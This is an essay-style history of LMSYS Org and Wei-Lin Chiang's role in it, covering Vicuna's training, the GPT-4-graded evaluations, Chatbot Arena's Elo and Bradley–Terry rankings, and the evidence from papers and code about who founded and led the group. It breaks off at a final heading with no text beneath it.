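# Wei-Lin Chiang and the founding of LMSYS Org

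## How the group came together in spring 2023

LMSYS Org, short for Large Model Systems Organization, is a research group that students and faculty from UC Berkeley, UC San Diego, Carnegie Mellon and other universities started in spring 2023. It made Vicuna, an early open chatbot in the style of ChatGPT, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. The Arena became a separate company in 2025, with Wei-Lin Chiang as chief technology officer. Chiang was one of nine junior researchers on the Vicuna project in 2023, and later profiles, some of them by his backers, present him as one of the central figures in the group's history.

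Chiang began his PhD at Berkeley in August 2020, at the Sky Computing Lab, which the computer scientist Ion Stoica directs. He had worked there on two projects unrelated to chatbots: SkyPilot, software that runs a computing job on whichever cloud is cheapest, and *Balsa* (2022), a system that learns by trial and error how to run database queries quickly.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, early in Chiang's third year. In *In The Arena*, a profile for Felicis, an investor in the Arena company, Quinn quotes him as wondering how to do research that was relevant to it. OpenAI didn't release the model or the details of its training, so the opportunity for such research came only in late February 2023, when Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models that researchers could obtain and modify. LLaMA could continue a text but had not been trained for conversation. In mid-March, a Stanford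 team showed with Alpaca how cheaply such training could be added. The team fine-tuned LLaMA (trained it further) on 52,000 example instructions and answers generated with an OpenAI model, for about $600 in all. In a 2024 Latent Space interview, *In the Arena*, Chiang named Alpaca as an inspiration and recalled that people at the time didn't really know how to fine-tune LLaMA.

### Two circles around one adviser

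The Vicuna team announced its chatbot on 30 March 2023. The announcement, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), listed nine students and three advisers from Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, UC San Diego and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. Most of the nine students had already written papers with others on the list. Those papers fall into two groups, and Chiang co-wrote papers in the smaller one.

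The wider group built systems for training and running very large models. *Alpa* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) presented a compiler that automatically works out how to split the training of a large model across many machines. Its joint first authors were Lianmin Zheng and Zhuohan Li, both PhD students of Stoica's, and Hao Zhang, a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley. The other authors included Yonghao Zhuang, who later worked on Vicuna, and all three of Vicuna's advisers: Stoica, his Berkeley colleague Joseph Gonzalez, and Eric Xing, who had posts at both Carnegie Mellon and MBZUAI. A second joint project, *FlexGen* (Sheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), followed in March 2023, the same month as Vicuna. It ran a model of 175 billion parameters on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory by moving data between the processor, the computer's main memory and its disk. Ying Sheng,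 the first author, was a PhD student at Stanford who spent 2023 and 2024 as a visiting researcher with Stoica and Gonzalez.

Chiang signed neither the Alpa paper nor the FlexGen paper. He belonged to the group around *SkyPilot* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which was presented at a networking conference that April. Its eleven authors include three of the Vicuna students, Chiang, Zhanghao Wu and Siyuan Zhuang, all at Berkeley. In his dissertation, *Sky Computing with Intercloud Brokers* (2024), Wu thanks Chiang as someone he worked closely with throughout his PhD. No student from the Alpa and FlexGen papers appears on the SkyPilot paper. Only Stoica signed all three, which makes his laboratory the obvious meeting place, but there were private ties as well. Wu names Li as a roommate, and at least five of the nine (Zheng, Sheng, Wu, Zhang and Yonghao Zhuang) had studied at Shanghai Jiao Tong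 University, the first three in the same selective undergraduate programme.

The group's connections beyond Berkeley came largely through Hao Zhang. He did his PhD at Carnegie Mellon under Xing, and from 2016 he also worked for Petuum, Xing's machine-learning start-up, where he rose to director of scalable machine learning. According to his curriculum vitae, he started at Berkeley in August 2020 and held his last Petuum post until January 2023, but his UC San Diego home page says he left Petuum for Berkeley in 2021. Either way, the team listed him under "students" even though he was still a Berkeley postdoc when Vicuna came out. He became a professor at San Diego in July 2023. Yonghao Zhuang had been Zhang's intern in 2021 before starting a PhD at Carnegie Mellon. The San Diego student was therefore probably Zi Lin, the only member who had no part in the earlier joint papers, unless the team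 was already counting Zhang's next job.

Zhang's old connections probably also explain how MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, became involved. He had taught a conference tutorial with Xing and Qirong Ho in 2021, and the Vicuna team thanked Ho, by then at MBZUAI, for supporting the cluster that served the chatbot to the public. MBZUAI published its own announcement on 11 April, and LMSYS still counts the university among its donors. Nobody has published what the help was worth in 2023 or who asked for it.

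*Building the Future*, a later profile by Balkansky and Reeder, describes Vicuna as the work of researchers within the Sky Computing Lab. They wrote it for the venture firm Sequoia, which had given Chiang a fellowship. The profile names Zheng, Sheng, Zhang and Chiang, with Stoica and Gonzalez as advisers. This is a fair description of where most of the group worked, since six of the nine were at Berkeley and Sheng was visiting, but it omits Xing and his institution, which helped to keep the demonstration running.

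### How the team made Vicuna

The training data came from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. The team collected about 70,000 conversations, converted the web pages back to formatted plain text, removed inappropriate and low-quality conversations, and split long ones into pieces short enough for the model to process at once. The Decoder's report on Vicuna pointed out that this source was cheaper than Stanford's, because the conversations were free and Stanford had paid OpenAI to generate its examples. They were also real dialogues with follow-up questions, whereas Alpaca's data consisted of single instructions.

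The team then modified Alpaca's training code. It adjusted the training objective for conversations of several turns, so that the model learned only from the chatbot's side of each exchange. It also raised the maximum text length from 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 2,048, and used two established memory-saving techniques to make the longer texts fit. It ran the training job through SkyPilot. Training the version with 13 billion parameters took one day on eight A100s, Nvidia's high-end processors at the time.

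SkyPilot made training cheaper by using "spot instances", spare capacity that cloud companies sell at a steep discount but may take back at any moment. When a machine is taken back, SkyPilot finds another, in a different region if necessary, and restarts the job from its last saved state. By the team's figures, this cut the cost of training the 13-billion-parameter model from around $1,000 to $300, and that of a smaller version from $500 to about $140.

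The $300 that became part of Vicuna's fame paid for only the last step of its training. MBZUAI's *Collaboration releases Vicuna* (2023) compares it with more than four million dollars for training ChatGPT. But Meta had already used 135,000 processor-hours to train the underlying LLaMA model, and OpenAI had paid for the system whose answers Vicuna learned to imitate.

Chiang likely had a hand in training Vicuna, but it is unclear whether he ran the training. He was a SkyPilot author and a member of the Vicuna team, and he and Wu were writing a paper on how to use spot instances when a job has a deadline. Wu says the tight timetable for Vicuna's release made them see how important that problem was. The announcement does not specify who did what, and Wu writes "we" throughout. SkyPilot's developers wrote that "the Vicuna team" did the training and that they had collaborated closely with it,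 as if the two groups were separate, although three people belonged to both.

According to Quinn, Chiang and his fellow students created Vicuna "over the course of about four months". That is exactly the time between the releases of ChatGPT and Vicuna, and it makes sense as the period in which Chiang turned from cloud software to chatbots. Building Vicuna must have taken less time, because when Vicuna was released, the model it started from had existed for only five weeks and the training code it adapted for little more than two. The code repository that the group published as FastChat dates from 19 March, eleven days before the announcement, according to the software directory Ecosyste.ms. Chiang's own descriptions in the two investor profiles, "a weekend project" and "just a fun project", fit these dates better.

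### The 92 per cent

The team claimed in the headline of its announcement that Vicuna had 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality, with an asterisk on the number. It based the figure on scores from GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The team chose eight categories of question, including role-play, coding and mathematics, and used GPT-4 to help write ten questions in each. It put all 80 questions to LLaMA, Alpaca, ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Vicuna. The team then gave GPT-4 Vicuna's answer together with one other chatbot's, and asked it to score both out of ten for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail.

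| Rival | Rival's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna as share of rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The 92 per cent figure is Vicuna's total score of 638 divided by ChatGPT's 693. Vicuna's score depended on which model it was compared with. On the same 80 questions, it scored 704 next to Alpaca and 638 next to ChatGPT. GPT-4 rated Vicuna as good as ChatGPT or better on 45 per cent of the questions and preferred ChatGPT on the rest, so the 92 per cent does not mean that users would hardly notice the difference.

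In the note attached to the asterisk, the team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". Further down, they wrote that the method was not yet rigorous, that language models tend to make things up, and that GPT-4 was poor at judging coding and mathematics.

In May 2023, outside researchers found that GPT-4's verdicts could depend on the order of the answers. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with the team's own questions and prompt, then swapped the two answers. GPT-4 changed its verdict on 37 of the 80 questions when comparing Vicuna with ChatGPT. Vicuna won 51.3 per cent of the time when its answer came first and 23.8 per cent when it came second, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore the order. Only four verdicts changed when GPT-4 compared Vicuna with Alpaca. The claim that Vicuna beat Alpaca,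 its Stanford rival, therefore holds up well under this test, but the headline claim that it came close to ChatGPT does not.

Wang and colleagues also had three researchers judge the ChatGPT and Vicuna answers by hand. GPT-4, used as the Vicuna team had used it, agreed with the researchers' majority verdict 52.7 per cent of the time. The average individual researcher agreed with it 71.7 per cent of the time, but that figure is inflated because each researcher's own vote counted towards the majority. Some later models also favour the first answer. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini did so on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could be due to chance.

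Chiang has given two accounts of why the group took up the problem of comparing chatbots. He told Balkansky and Reeder that critics doubted Vicuna was really better, and the researchers wanted a scientific way to convince them. He told Latent Space that evaluation was the biggest challenge during development, before there were any critics to answer. The second account is better supported, because the team devoted a whole section of its announcement to how to evaluate a chatbot and ended that section by calling the question open. Criticism may well have added urgency. Rivalry also played some part. Chiang joked to Quinn that the aim was to prove Berkeley better than Stanford, though Sheng was a Stanford student and the team had thanked two of Alpaca's makers for their advice.

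Chiang told Latent Space that Chatbot Arena developed gradually. New fine-tuned models were appearing every week, and the group already had a website where people could talk to Vicuna. It added other models to the site, then a view that showed two of them side by side, and then hid their names and let visitors vote. This last version opened as Chatbot Arena in early May.

### When the name LMSYS appears

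The people who released Vicuna signed as "The Vicuna Team" and described their work as a joint effort of several institutions. They began using the name LMSYS at the same time, first as a web address. Balkansky and Reeder report that the group quickly bought the domain lmsys.org to host the announcement and the demonstration.

The exact date when the name LMSYS was first used is uncertain. The FastChat repository of 19 March belongs to a GitHub account called "lm-sys", but GitHub lets owners rename accounts and move repositories, so the account may have acquired that name, or the repository, later. The announcement of 30 March lists "LMSYS" as a contact, with a matching email address. However, the team edited that text after publishing it, adding among other things a link to a paper it wrote later, and may have added the contact line then too. The earliest firm date is 11 April 2023, when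 MBZUAI directed readers to Vicuna at an address under lmsys.org. The name was very probably in use by 30 March, since the team needed a website for the announcement. At that point it was the name of a website and a code account, and the twelve people behind them still called themselves after their chatbot.

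## What LMSYS Org said it was, and who is called a founder

In August 2023 Joseph Gonzalez, one of Vicuna's three advisers, explained why the group had given itself a name in a podcast interview, SuperDataScience's *Vicuña, Gorilla, Chatbot Arena and Socially Beneficial LLMs* (2023). Asked whether LMSYS was a Berkeley organisation too, he said yes, with qualifications. He recalled that "we" had created it while launching Vicuna, as an umbrella for the research. The group had collaborators at Stanford, UC San Diego and, he thought, Carnegie Mellon, and many of the Berkeley students belonged to both the Sky Computing Lab and Berkeley AI Research, another laboratory. A separate name avoided tying the work to either lab. Gonzalez was there at the time and was speaking less than five months later, so this is one of the better accounts of how LMSYS began. He didn't single out any founder.

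### From making things to incubating them

By June 2023, LMSYS's About page described it as "an open research organization" founded by students and faculty from UC Berkeley in collaboration with UC San Diego and Carnegie Mellon. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a short blog post from that month, paraphrases the page but leaves out the two partner universities. LMSYS aimed to make large models accessible to everyone by jointly developing open models, datasets, systems and evaluation tools. Its members trained and released language models and wrote software for training and running such models across many machines.

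The group also described itself in one line, saying that it develops large models and systems that are "open, accessible, and scalable". The line was in use by August 2023, when SuperDataScience repeated it almost word for word in its summary of the Gonzalez interview. It also appears on the LMSYS page at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and was still on the LMSYS home page in June 2026.

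Chatbot Arena got its own mission in March 2024, when its team published a policy for the site. LMSYS (2024) gave the Arena's purpose as advancing the development and understanding of language models "through live, open, and community-driven evaluations". This purpose did not include building models or the software to run them. The team also set rules for running the site as a permanent public service. The public ranking would include only models that outsiders could use, the team would periodically release 20 per cent of the votes, and the site would rely on donations of money and computing credits with no conditions attached. The "we" in the policy is the Arena team, which already had its own purpose, rules and funding statement half a year before it separated from LMSYS.

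The policy credits the Arena to "members from LMSYS and UC Berkeley SkyLab", as if these were separate groups, although Chiang, Zheng and Stoica belonged to both. That wording may be later than the original policy. The text is marked as last updated on 31 May 2024, but somebody must have edited it afterwards, because it contains the address lmarena.ai, which the site adopted only that September. After the separation, LMArena credited LMSYS less consistently. It kept both names in its Hugging Face description, which Chiang's account was the last to edit, but on its former blog it credited only researchers from the Berkeley laboratory.

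The current About page dates from after September 2024, when the group incorporated. LMSYS now introduces itself as a 501(c)(3), a tax-exempt charity under US law, "focused on incubating open-source projects and research". The next sentences are close to the 2023 text. LMSYS still aims to make large models accessible to everyone by co-developing open models, datasets, systems and evaluation tools, and still mentions training language models and building distributed systems. On its *Projects* page from May 2026, LMSYS still says it "develops" those four things and doesn't mention incubation.

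"Incubating" is new, and it implies that projects will leave. LMSYS marks Chatbot Arena as "graduated" on the About page, though the Projects page still lists it among the organisation's own work without that label. The new word fit the circumstances, since the Arena's departure and the incorporation came in the same month. It also describes some of what LMSYS has done since. In November 2025, LMSYS (2025) offered up to $50,000 each over two years to doctoral students in the United States who had contributed to open-source AI infrastructure. But the organisation still makes things itself, and the newest posts on its home page in June 2026 were technical reports on serving and training models, two of them about extensions to SGLang, its software for running large models fast.

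LMSYS also changed how it describes its origin, which matters more for the question of founders. In 2023 it wrote that students and faculty had founded it. On its current page, it says it "originated from a multi-university collaboration" and does not mention founders.

### Which universities

The list of universities has changed nearly every time somebody has drawn it up.

| Account | Date | Universities |
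|---|---|---|
| Vicuna announcement | March 2023 | Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, UC San Diego, MBZUAI |
| LMSYS About page | by June 2023 | Berkeley, with UC San Diego and Carnegie Mellon |
| Gonzalez's interview | August 2023 | Berkeley, Stanford, UC San Diego, "I think" Carnegie Mellon |
| Present LMSYS About page | after September 2024 | Berkeley, Stanford, UC San Diego, Carnegie Mellon, MBZUAI |

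Stanford is the strangest omission from the 2023 statement, because Ying Sheng was a Stanford student and by several accounts one of the central people. Perhaps the group counted her as a Berkeley researcher, since she was visiting there that year. The 2024 paper *Chatbot Arena*, which describes the voting site, lists Sheng under Stanford and Hao Zhang under UC San Diego. It doesn't list Carnegie Mellon or MBZUAI because nobody from either was an author. MBZUAI's place on the list of founding universities depends largely on Eric Xing, who also had a post at Carnegie Mellon, so his involvement alone could explain the inclusion of either university or both. MBZUAI was also a donor, which gave LMSYS a further reason to include it later.

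The lists reflect the affiliations of a handful of people who were changing jobs or had two at once, not an agreement between institutions. They don't clarify Chiang's place in LMSYS Org, because he was at Berkeley throughout and every list includes Berkeley.

### The people who say they founded it

LMSYS was not a legal entity for its first year and a half, so no incorporation in 2023 settled who its founders were. The remaining evidence is what the members have written about themselves and one another.

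Zhang's claim is the easiest to date. On his UC San Diego page he wrote that he had co-founded "the non-profit LMSYS Org" and helped to run it. The most recent talk on that page is from April 2024, five months before the incorporation, so he must have meant the informal group and used "non-profit" in its everyday sense. It is also unclear which projects belonged to LMSYS, which may help explain why its founders are hard to count. Zhang listed vLLM, a popular program for running language models, among the things "we maintain". In *How to train your Vicuna*, a seminar at Imperial College London in October 2023, he had presented it as joint work with members of "the LMSYS Org team". Balkansky and Reeder treat vLLM as a separate project by other students in the Sky Computing Lab.

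Lianmin Zheng also writes, in a 2025 speaker biography for the Linux Foundation, that he co-founded LMSYS.org "to advance open research on large models". He too seems to mean the group of 2023, because the achievements he lists include "open models with millions of downloads", and Vicuna is the obvious example. The current LMSYS About page lists the same achievements in almost the same words. Zheng had already used the list on his own website as a doctoral student, so he probably wrote that part of the About page, or someone copied it from him.

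Sheng writes, "We founded LMSYS as a non-profit corporation", and gives the purpose as incubating early-stage open-source projects. LMSYS explains its September 2024 incorporation in nearly the same terms, so she is very likely describing the corporation and not the group that released Vicuna. She doesn't specify who "we" are. The "Ying and Lianmin Giving Fund" paid for the 2025 fellowships, which shows that she and Zheng were still closely involved with the corporation a year later, but doesn't establish who started the group in 2023.

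Anastasios Angelopoulos, the statistician who became chief executive of the Arena company, did include Sheng among the creators of LMSYS. In a Latent Space interview the day after he and Chiang announced that the Arena would leave LMSYS, the hosts asked what would become of the organisation. Angelopoulos replied that it had started "as like a student club", and Chiang added, "Student driven." Angelopoulos then described Zheng and Sheng as the people who had created LMSYS and had since moved on to SGLang. Chiang didn't correct him, and said a moment later that they wanted to support new projects.

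This is the most direct statement about the founding from Chiang's side, and Angelopoulos had no obvious reason to understate his own partner's role. But by his own account he joined the Arena project a couple of months in, so he was repeating what he had learned from others about the start. He was also explaining a separation, which is easier to do if LMSYS belongs to one pair and the Arena to another. "Student club" is a loose description of a group that had three professors as advisers and described itself as the work of students and faculty. Chiang didn't object, but the conversation was friendly and fast-moving, so that is weak evidence that he agreed with every word.

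DataFunSummit's *LLM Ranking Arena*, an outside summary of the Arena's first results, names yet another pair as the founders, Zheng and Zhang. The summary is carelessly written, giving Vicuna 130 billion parameters instead of 13 billion, so it is weak evidence of anything except that people outside the group had heard those two names.

Zheng is the only person named as a founder in all these versions. The evidence for Zhang is his own statement and one poor outside source, while the evidence for Sheng is Angelopoulos's statement for 2023 and her own for 2024. None of these versions mentions Chiang as a founder of LMSYS.

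### What Chiang has called himself

Chiang's own record begins with a CV from about the summer of 2023, when the Arena had collected some 50,000 votes. Under "Projects", he lists SkyPilot first, followed by Vicuna, FastChat (the group's code for training, serving and evaluating chatbots) and the work on using language models as judges. The name LMSYS appears only in web addresses, and he gives no title in the organisation. The work experience section lists only four student internships, at Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Microsoft, so an unpaid research group had no natural place there.

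That December he gave a talk at his old department at National Taiwan University. In *Open-Source AI Projects at UC Berkeley & LMSys*, Chiang (2023) presented Vicuna and Chatbot Arena as projects of both UC Berkeley and LMSYS. The biography printed with the abstract describes him as "behind the creation of Vicuna" and of FastChat. This is a strong claim about the projects, but the biography makes no claim about the organisation.

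Such silences prove little, since Zheng also described LMSYS on his website as a shared effort in his last year as a doctoral student and didn't call himself a founder, although he did so later and others agree that he was one. Students in 2023 had more to gain from a well-known model or paper than from a title in a group that wasn't a legal entity. Siyuan Zhuang, another of the nine Vicuna students, describes himself only as "affiliated" to LMSYS Org. A press article, *Cal Students' AI Fight Club Makes Tech Giants Sweat in Free-for-All*, describes Chiang as the originator of the Arena but only as "an associate" of LMSYS.

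Chiang's later silence is a little more telling, because by then "founder" was a title worth having. SourcePulse's *Wei-Lin Chiang* reproduces his GitHub profile from August 2025, which read "Cofounder of LMArena". He had reason to name LMArena rather than LMSYS, because it was his job and its team had spent a year explaining to the public that the two were different. In his CV, his Taiwan talk, the Latent Space interview and the two investor profiles, he speaks of what "we" built and never says he founded LMSYS.

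Whether Chiang counts as a founder anyway depends on how broadly the word is used. If it covers all the "students and faculty" of the 2023 About page, he has as good a claim as anyone else who released Vicuna, since he was on the team when the LMSYS name first appeared. If it means only the few people who set up and ran the organisation, his claim has to be inferred from his work, because neither he nor his colleagues have said he was one of them.

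The company's founders are not in doubt. Arena dates its formation to 2025, and *Beyond Leaderboards* (Midha, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025), a podcast page from the investor a16z, names Angelopoulos, Chiang and Stoica as its co-founders. Confusion arises when writers backdate this title to 2023. Quinn writes that Chiang and Angelopoulos "had created Arena" as doctoral students, though further down he says Angelopoulos joined a project whose foundations were already in place. He never mentions LMSYS, and describes the Arena's first home only as a "Berkeley-backed site".

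## What papers and code show about who did what

Neither Chiang nor his colleagues have called him a founder of LMSYS, so his role in the group has to be inferred from its projects. LMSYS lists these under evaluation, systems and datasets, with Vicuna and LongChat in a fourth group, models. Papers in this field usually list the people who did most of the work first and the professors last, so the names at the front are a rough guide to who led.

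| Kind | Project | What it is | Leading names | Chiang's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Vicuna | Chatbot | Zheng and Hao Zhang (contacts) | One of nine, in alphabetical order |
| Models | LongChat | Chatbots for long texts | Dacheng Li, Rulin Shao | Not an author |
| Systems | FastChat | Code for training, serving and evaluating chatbots | Zheng | Second most active contributor |
| Systems | S-LoRA | Software for serving thousands of customised versions of a model at once | Sheng, Shiyi Cao | Not an author |
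| Systems | SGLang | Software for running large models fast | Zheng, Sheng | Not an author |
| Systems | RouteLLM | Software that sends easy questions to cheaper models | Isaac Ong | Fourth author |
| Evaluation | Chatbot Arena | Public voting site | Zheng and Sheng, later Chiang | Third, later first |
| Evaluation | MT-Bench | 80 test questions, graded by GPT-4 | Zheng, Chiang, Sheng | Joint first author |
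| Evaluation | Arena-Hard | Hard test questions drawn from Arena conversations | Tianle Li, Chiang | Second author |
| Data | LMSYS-Chat-1M | One million conversations from the group's website | Zheng, Chiang | Joint first author |

Chiang worked on all three evaluation projects and on the largest dataset. He also co-wrote RouteLLM, but not S-LoRA or SGLang, although he came from a systems laboratory. Zheng has a leading place in every group. In the last year of his doctorate, he wrote on his website that he led Vicuna, Chatbot Arena and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

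vLLM probably doesn't belong in the table, although Hao Zhang's page implies that it does. It is best described as a sister project with many of the same people. LMSYS's list of systems includes SGLang, S-LoRA and FastChat but not vLLM. That omission alone proves little, because the list is recent and incomplete (it also leaves out Vicuna) and vLLM is now a rival to SGLang. FastChat's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, is better evidence. Under "News", the developers list what "we released" in 2023, including Vicuna, LongChat and MT-Bench. They mention vLLM only as an optional add-on for faster serving. The projects are easy to confuse because five of the nine Vicuna students, including Zhang, co-wrote the vLLM paper. Its first two authors were Woosuk Kwon, who wasn't on the Vicuna team, and Zhuohan Li, who was.

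### Chiang's place in the author lists

Researchers often cite Vicuna as "Chiang et al.", as does *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Chiang's name comes first because the citation follows the announcement's list of students, which is alphabetical, so the order doesn't show that Chiang led the project. LMSYS directed questions about the work to Zheng and Hao Zhang.

The later lists are not alphabetical, and Chiang rises through them.

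| Work | Date | Names with an asterisk | Chiang | Angelopoulos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena launch post | May 2023 | Zheng, Sheng | Third of 6 | Absent |
| LLM-as-a-judge paper | June 2023 | Zheng, Chiang, Sheng | Second of 13 | Absent |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M paper | September 2023 | Zheng, Chiang | Second of 13 | Absent |
| Chatbot Arena paper | March 2024 | Chiang, Zheng | First of 11 | Fourth |

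On the three papers, the asterisk stands for "joint first authors" or "equal contribution". The launch post doesn't explain its asterisk, which presumably means the same thing. The asterisks don't show who wrote the code, ran the experiments or had the ideas. The order of names within an equal group may mean very little, so Chiang's move ahead of Zheng in 2024 is weak evidence by itself. The contact address on the 2024 paper is stronger evidence, because it is Chiang's, whereas Zheng and Zhang were the contacts for Vicuna a year earlier. By then Zheng and Sheng were also working on SGLang, which they released in January 2024.

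### The launch of Chatbot Arena

When the side-by-side comparison on the Vicuna site became Chatbot Arena, the important change was to hide the models' names until after the vote. Chiang told Latent Space that this let the community decide which model was better, "not us arguing". In the summer of 2023, visitors could still chat with a single model or choose two to compare, but only votes on anonymous pairs counted towards the ranking.

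LMSYS's *Benchmarking LLMs in the Wild with Elo Ratings*, published on 3 May 2023, gave the first results, based on about 4,700 votes on nine models collected from 24 April. The team wanted to rank many models in a single order without testing every pair thoroughly, and to place a new model after relatively few votes. It wrote that the GPT-4 grading it had used for Vicuna did not provide scalable and incremental ratings, so it used Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players.

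Elo gives each model a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts how often one model will beat the other. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, the standard formula is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, and A should win about 64 per cent of the time. In the first ranking, Vicuna had 1,169 points and the runner-up, a Berkeley chatbot called Koala, had 1,082. With that 87-point lead, Vicuna should win about 62 per cent of their contests. Against StableLM, which came last with 858, it should win about 86 per cent.

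After each vote, a model's new rating is its old rating plus K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E is the chance of winning that the formula predicted, and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings change. A model with a 64 per cent chance of winning therefore gains 0.36 K if it wins and drops 0.64 K if it loses, and its opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction.

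The first ranking had limits. The group's own model came first, and none of the nine models was a commercial product. The team had also begun by favouring pairs it expected to be strong, and only later switched to choosing pairs evenly. One week later, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) ranked 13 models, including commercial ones such as GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, using 13,000 votes. By 19 June, the total had reached 42,000, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023). But Angelopoulos told Latent Space that usage fell after the launch and that at some point the project "did not look promising".

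Zheng, Sheng, Chiang, Hao Zhang, Gonzalez and Stoica signed the launch post. They thanked "other members of the Vicuna team" for feedback, so the Arena was from the start the work of a smaller group than Vicuna. Somebody has edited the post since, because it now contains the site's later address and asks readers to cite the 2024 paper, which lists Chiang first. But the copy on LMArena's news site still lists Chiang third, after Zheng and Sheng. Chiang's own organisation had no reason to move him behind two people who had left the project, so the byline is very probably the original one.

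### GPT-4 as a judge

The six people who wrote the launch post and seven others then tested whether GPT-4 could stand in for human voters, a question the Vicuna announcement had left open. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's verdicts with two sets of human votes.

The first set of votes came from MT-Bench, for which the team wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories. In one, the model must write a travel post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered all the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. The second set was a random sample of 3,000 votes from the Arena's first 30,000.

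The team knew by then that GPT-4 tended to pick whichever answer came first. When it showed GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65 per cent of the time. For the main comparison, the team therefore had GPT-4 judge every pair twice, once in each order. It counted a win only if the same answer won both times, and recorded a tie if the verdicts conflicted.

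| Votes compared | GPT-4 and people | Two people | Pure chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| MT-Bench, with ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Arena, without ties | 87% | not measured | 50% |
| Arena, with ties | 64% | not measured | 33% |

The MT-Bench figures are for the first question of each pair, and the follow-up figures are similar. The paper's headline claim, that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80 per cent of the time, depends on leaving out ties, which removes about a third of the MT-Bench comparisons, including those where GPT-4 gave inconsistent verdicts. The more modest claim, that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, holds on MT-Bench with or without ties.

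The team also found that GPT-4 could misjudge answers to math problems that it could solve itself. In 20 trials designed to expose this, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times. That fell to three when it first solved the problem on its own and then received its solution as a reference.

Vicuna also scored lower relative to ChatGPT on the new test than on the old one. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave the 13-billion-parameter version an average of 6.39 out of ten and gave GPT-3.5, then the standard ChatGPT model, 7.94. Vicuna's score was therefore 80 per cent of ChatGPT's, compared with 92 per cent in the original announcement, although the questions and the grading method were different. Researchers cite Vicuna under Chiang's name, and he was also a joint first author of the paper that corrected the best-known claim about it.

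### What changed with the 2024 paper

By January 2024, the Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. In the paper *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) described the site and replaced Elo with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. Both use the same kind of curve to turn a difference in scores into a chance of winning. But Elo changes the ratings after each vote, so the result depends on the order of the votes. Bradley–Terry finds the scores that best fit all the votes at once. Fitting them together suits language models better than chess players, since a fixed version of a model doesn't improve with practice.

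The paper also added margins of error, a test for suspicious voters and a rule for choosing the pairs of models where another vote would be most informative. In a simulation, estimating the models' win rates to a given precision took 4,400 votes with that rule and 6,800 with random pairing. The difference was much smaller for the overall scores (16,400 votes against 17,200).

The team checked the quality of the votes by asking Berkeley graduate students to judge some of the same answers, with time to look up facts. Ordinary voters agreed with these experts 73 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the expert and the models, and the experts agreed with each other 79 to 90 per cent of the time. The team attributed most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. They also warned that the site's users were probably mainly enthusiasts and researchers, so the ranking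 may not reflect what other people want from a chatbot.

The statistician Angelopoulos, whose name appears here for the first time, probably produced much of this new material. He told Latent Space that he had joined "to do the statistical aspects". His adviser, the Berkeley statistician Michael Jordan, was also a new author. The paper doesn't list who did the statistics, but nobody named on the launch post had a comparable background.

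### Code and upkeep

Contributions to FastChat, the code behind both Vicuna and the Arena, point to Zheng as the main developer and Chiang as the second. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / lm-sys / FastChat issue stats* lists 565 pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, of which Zheng made 74, Chiang 32 and Sheng seven. The count is undated, but it must be from after March 2024, because it includes requests more than a year old and the repository was created in March 2023. Pull requests are a crude measure, because one may correct a single word or add a whole feature, and developers with full access can change the code without making one. The gap between Zheng and Chiang is large enough to be meaningful, but Sheng's seven clearly understate the role of someone the group named as a joint lead of the Arena.

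Hugging Face's *Commit History* for the public ranking page shows a handover from Zheng to Chiang. The first two entries, both from 20 May 2023, are Zheng's. By March and April 2024, Chiang was making nearly all the changes. He posted nine dated updates between 5 August and 15 September 2024, and he was still updating the page that winter. This fits what Angelopoulos told Quinn, that around spring 2024 Chiang began carrying his laptop to every meal and errand so that he could get the site back online if something broke.

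Little of this work would earn anyone a higher place in a paper's author list, but the Arena would have been useless without it. The same is true of raising money and dealing with companies. The group ran the site on dozens of expensive processors and kept it free to use. In the 2024 paper, it thanked six sponsors, including Kaggle, a16z and MBZUAI, and wrote that it was working with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to add their newest models. Neither the papers nor the code shows who found the sponsors or persuaded the companies. Chiang may well have done more of this than his place on the launch post suggests, but Zheng, Stoica or others may have too.

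### Did two people create the Arena?

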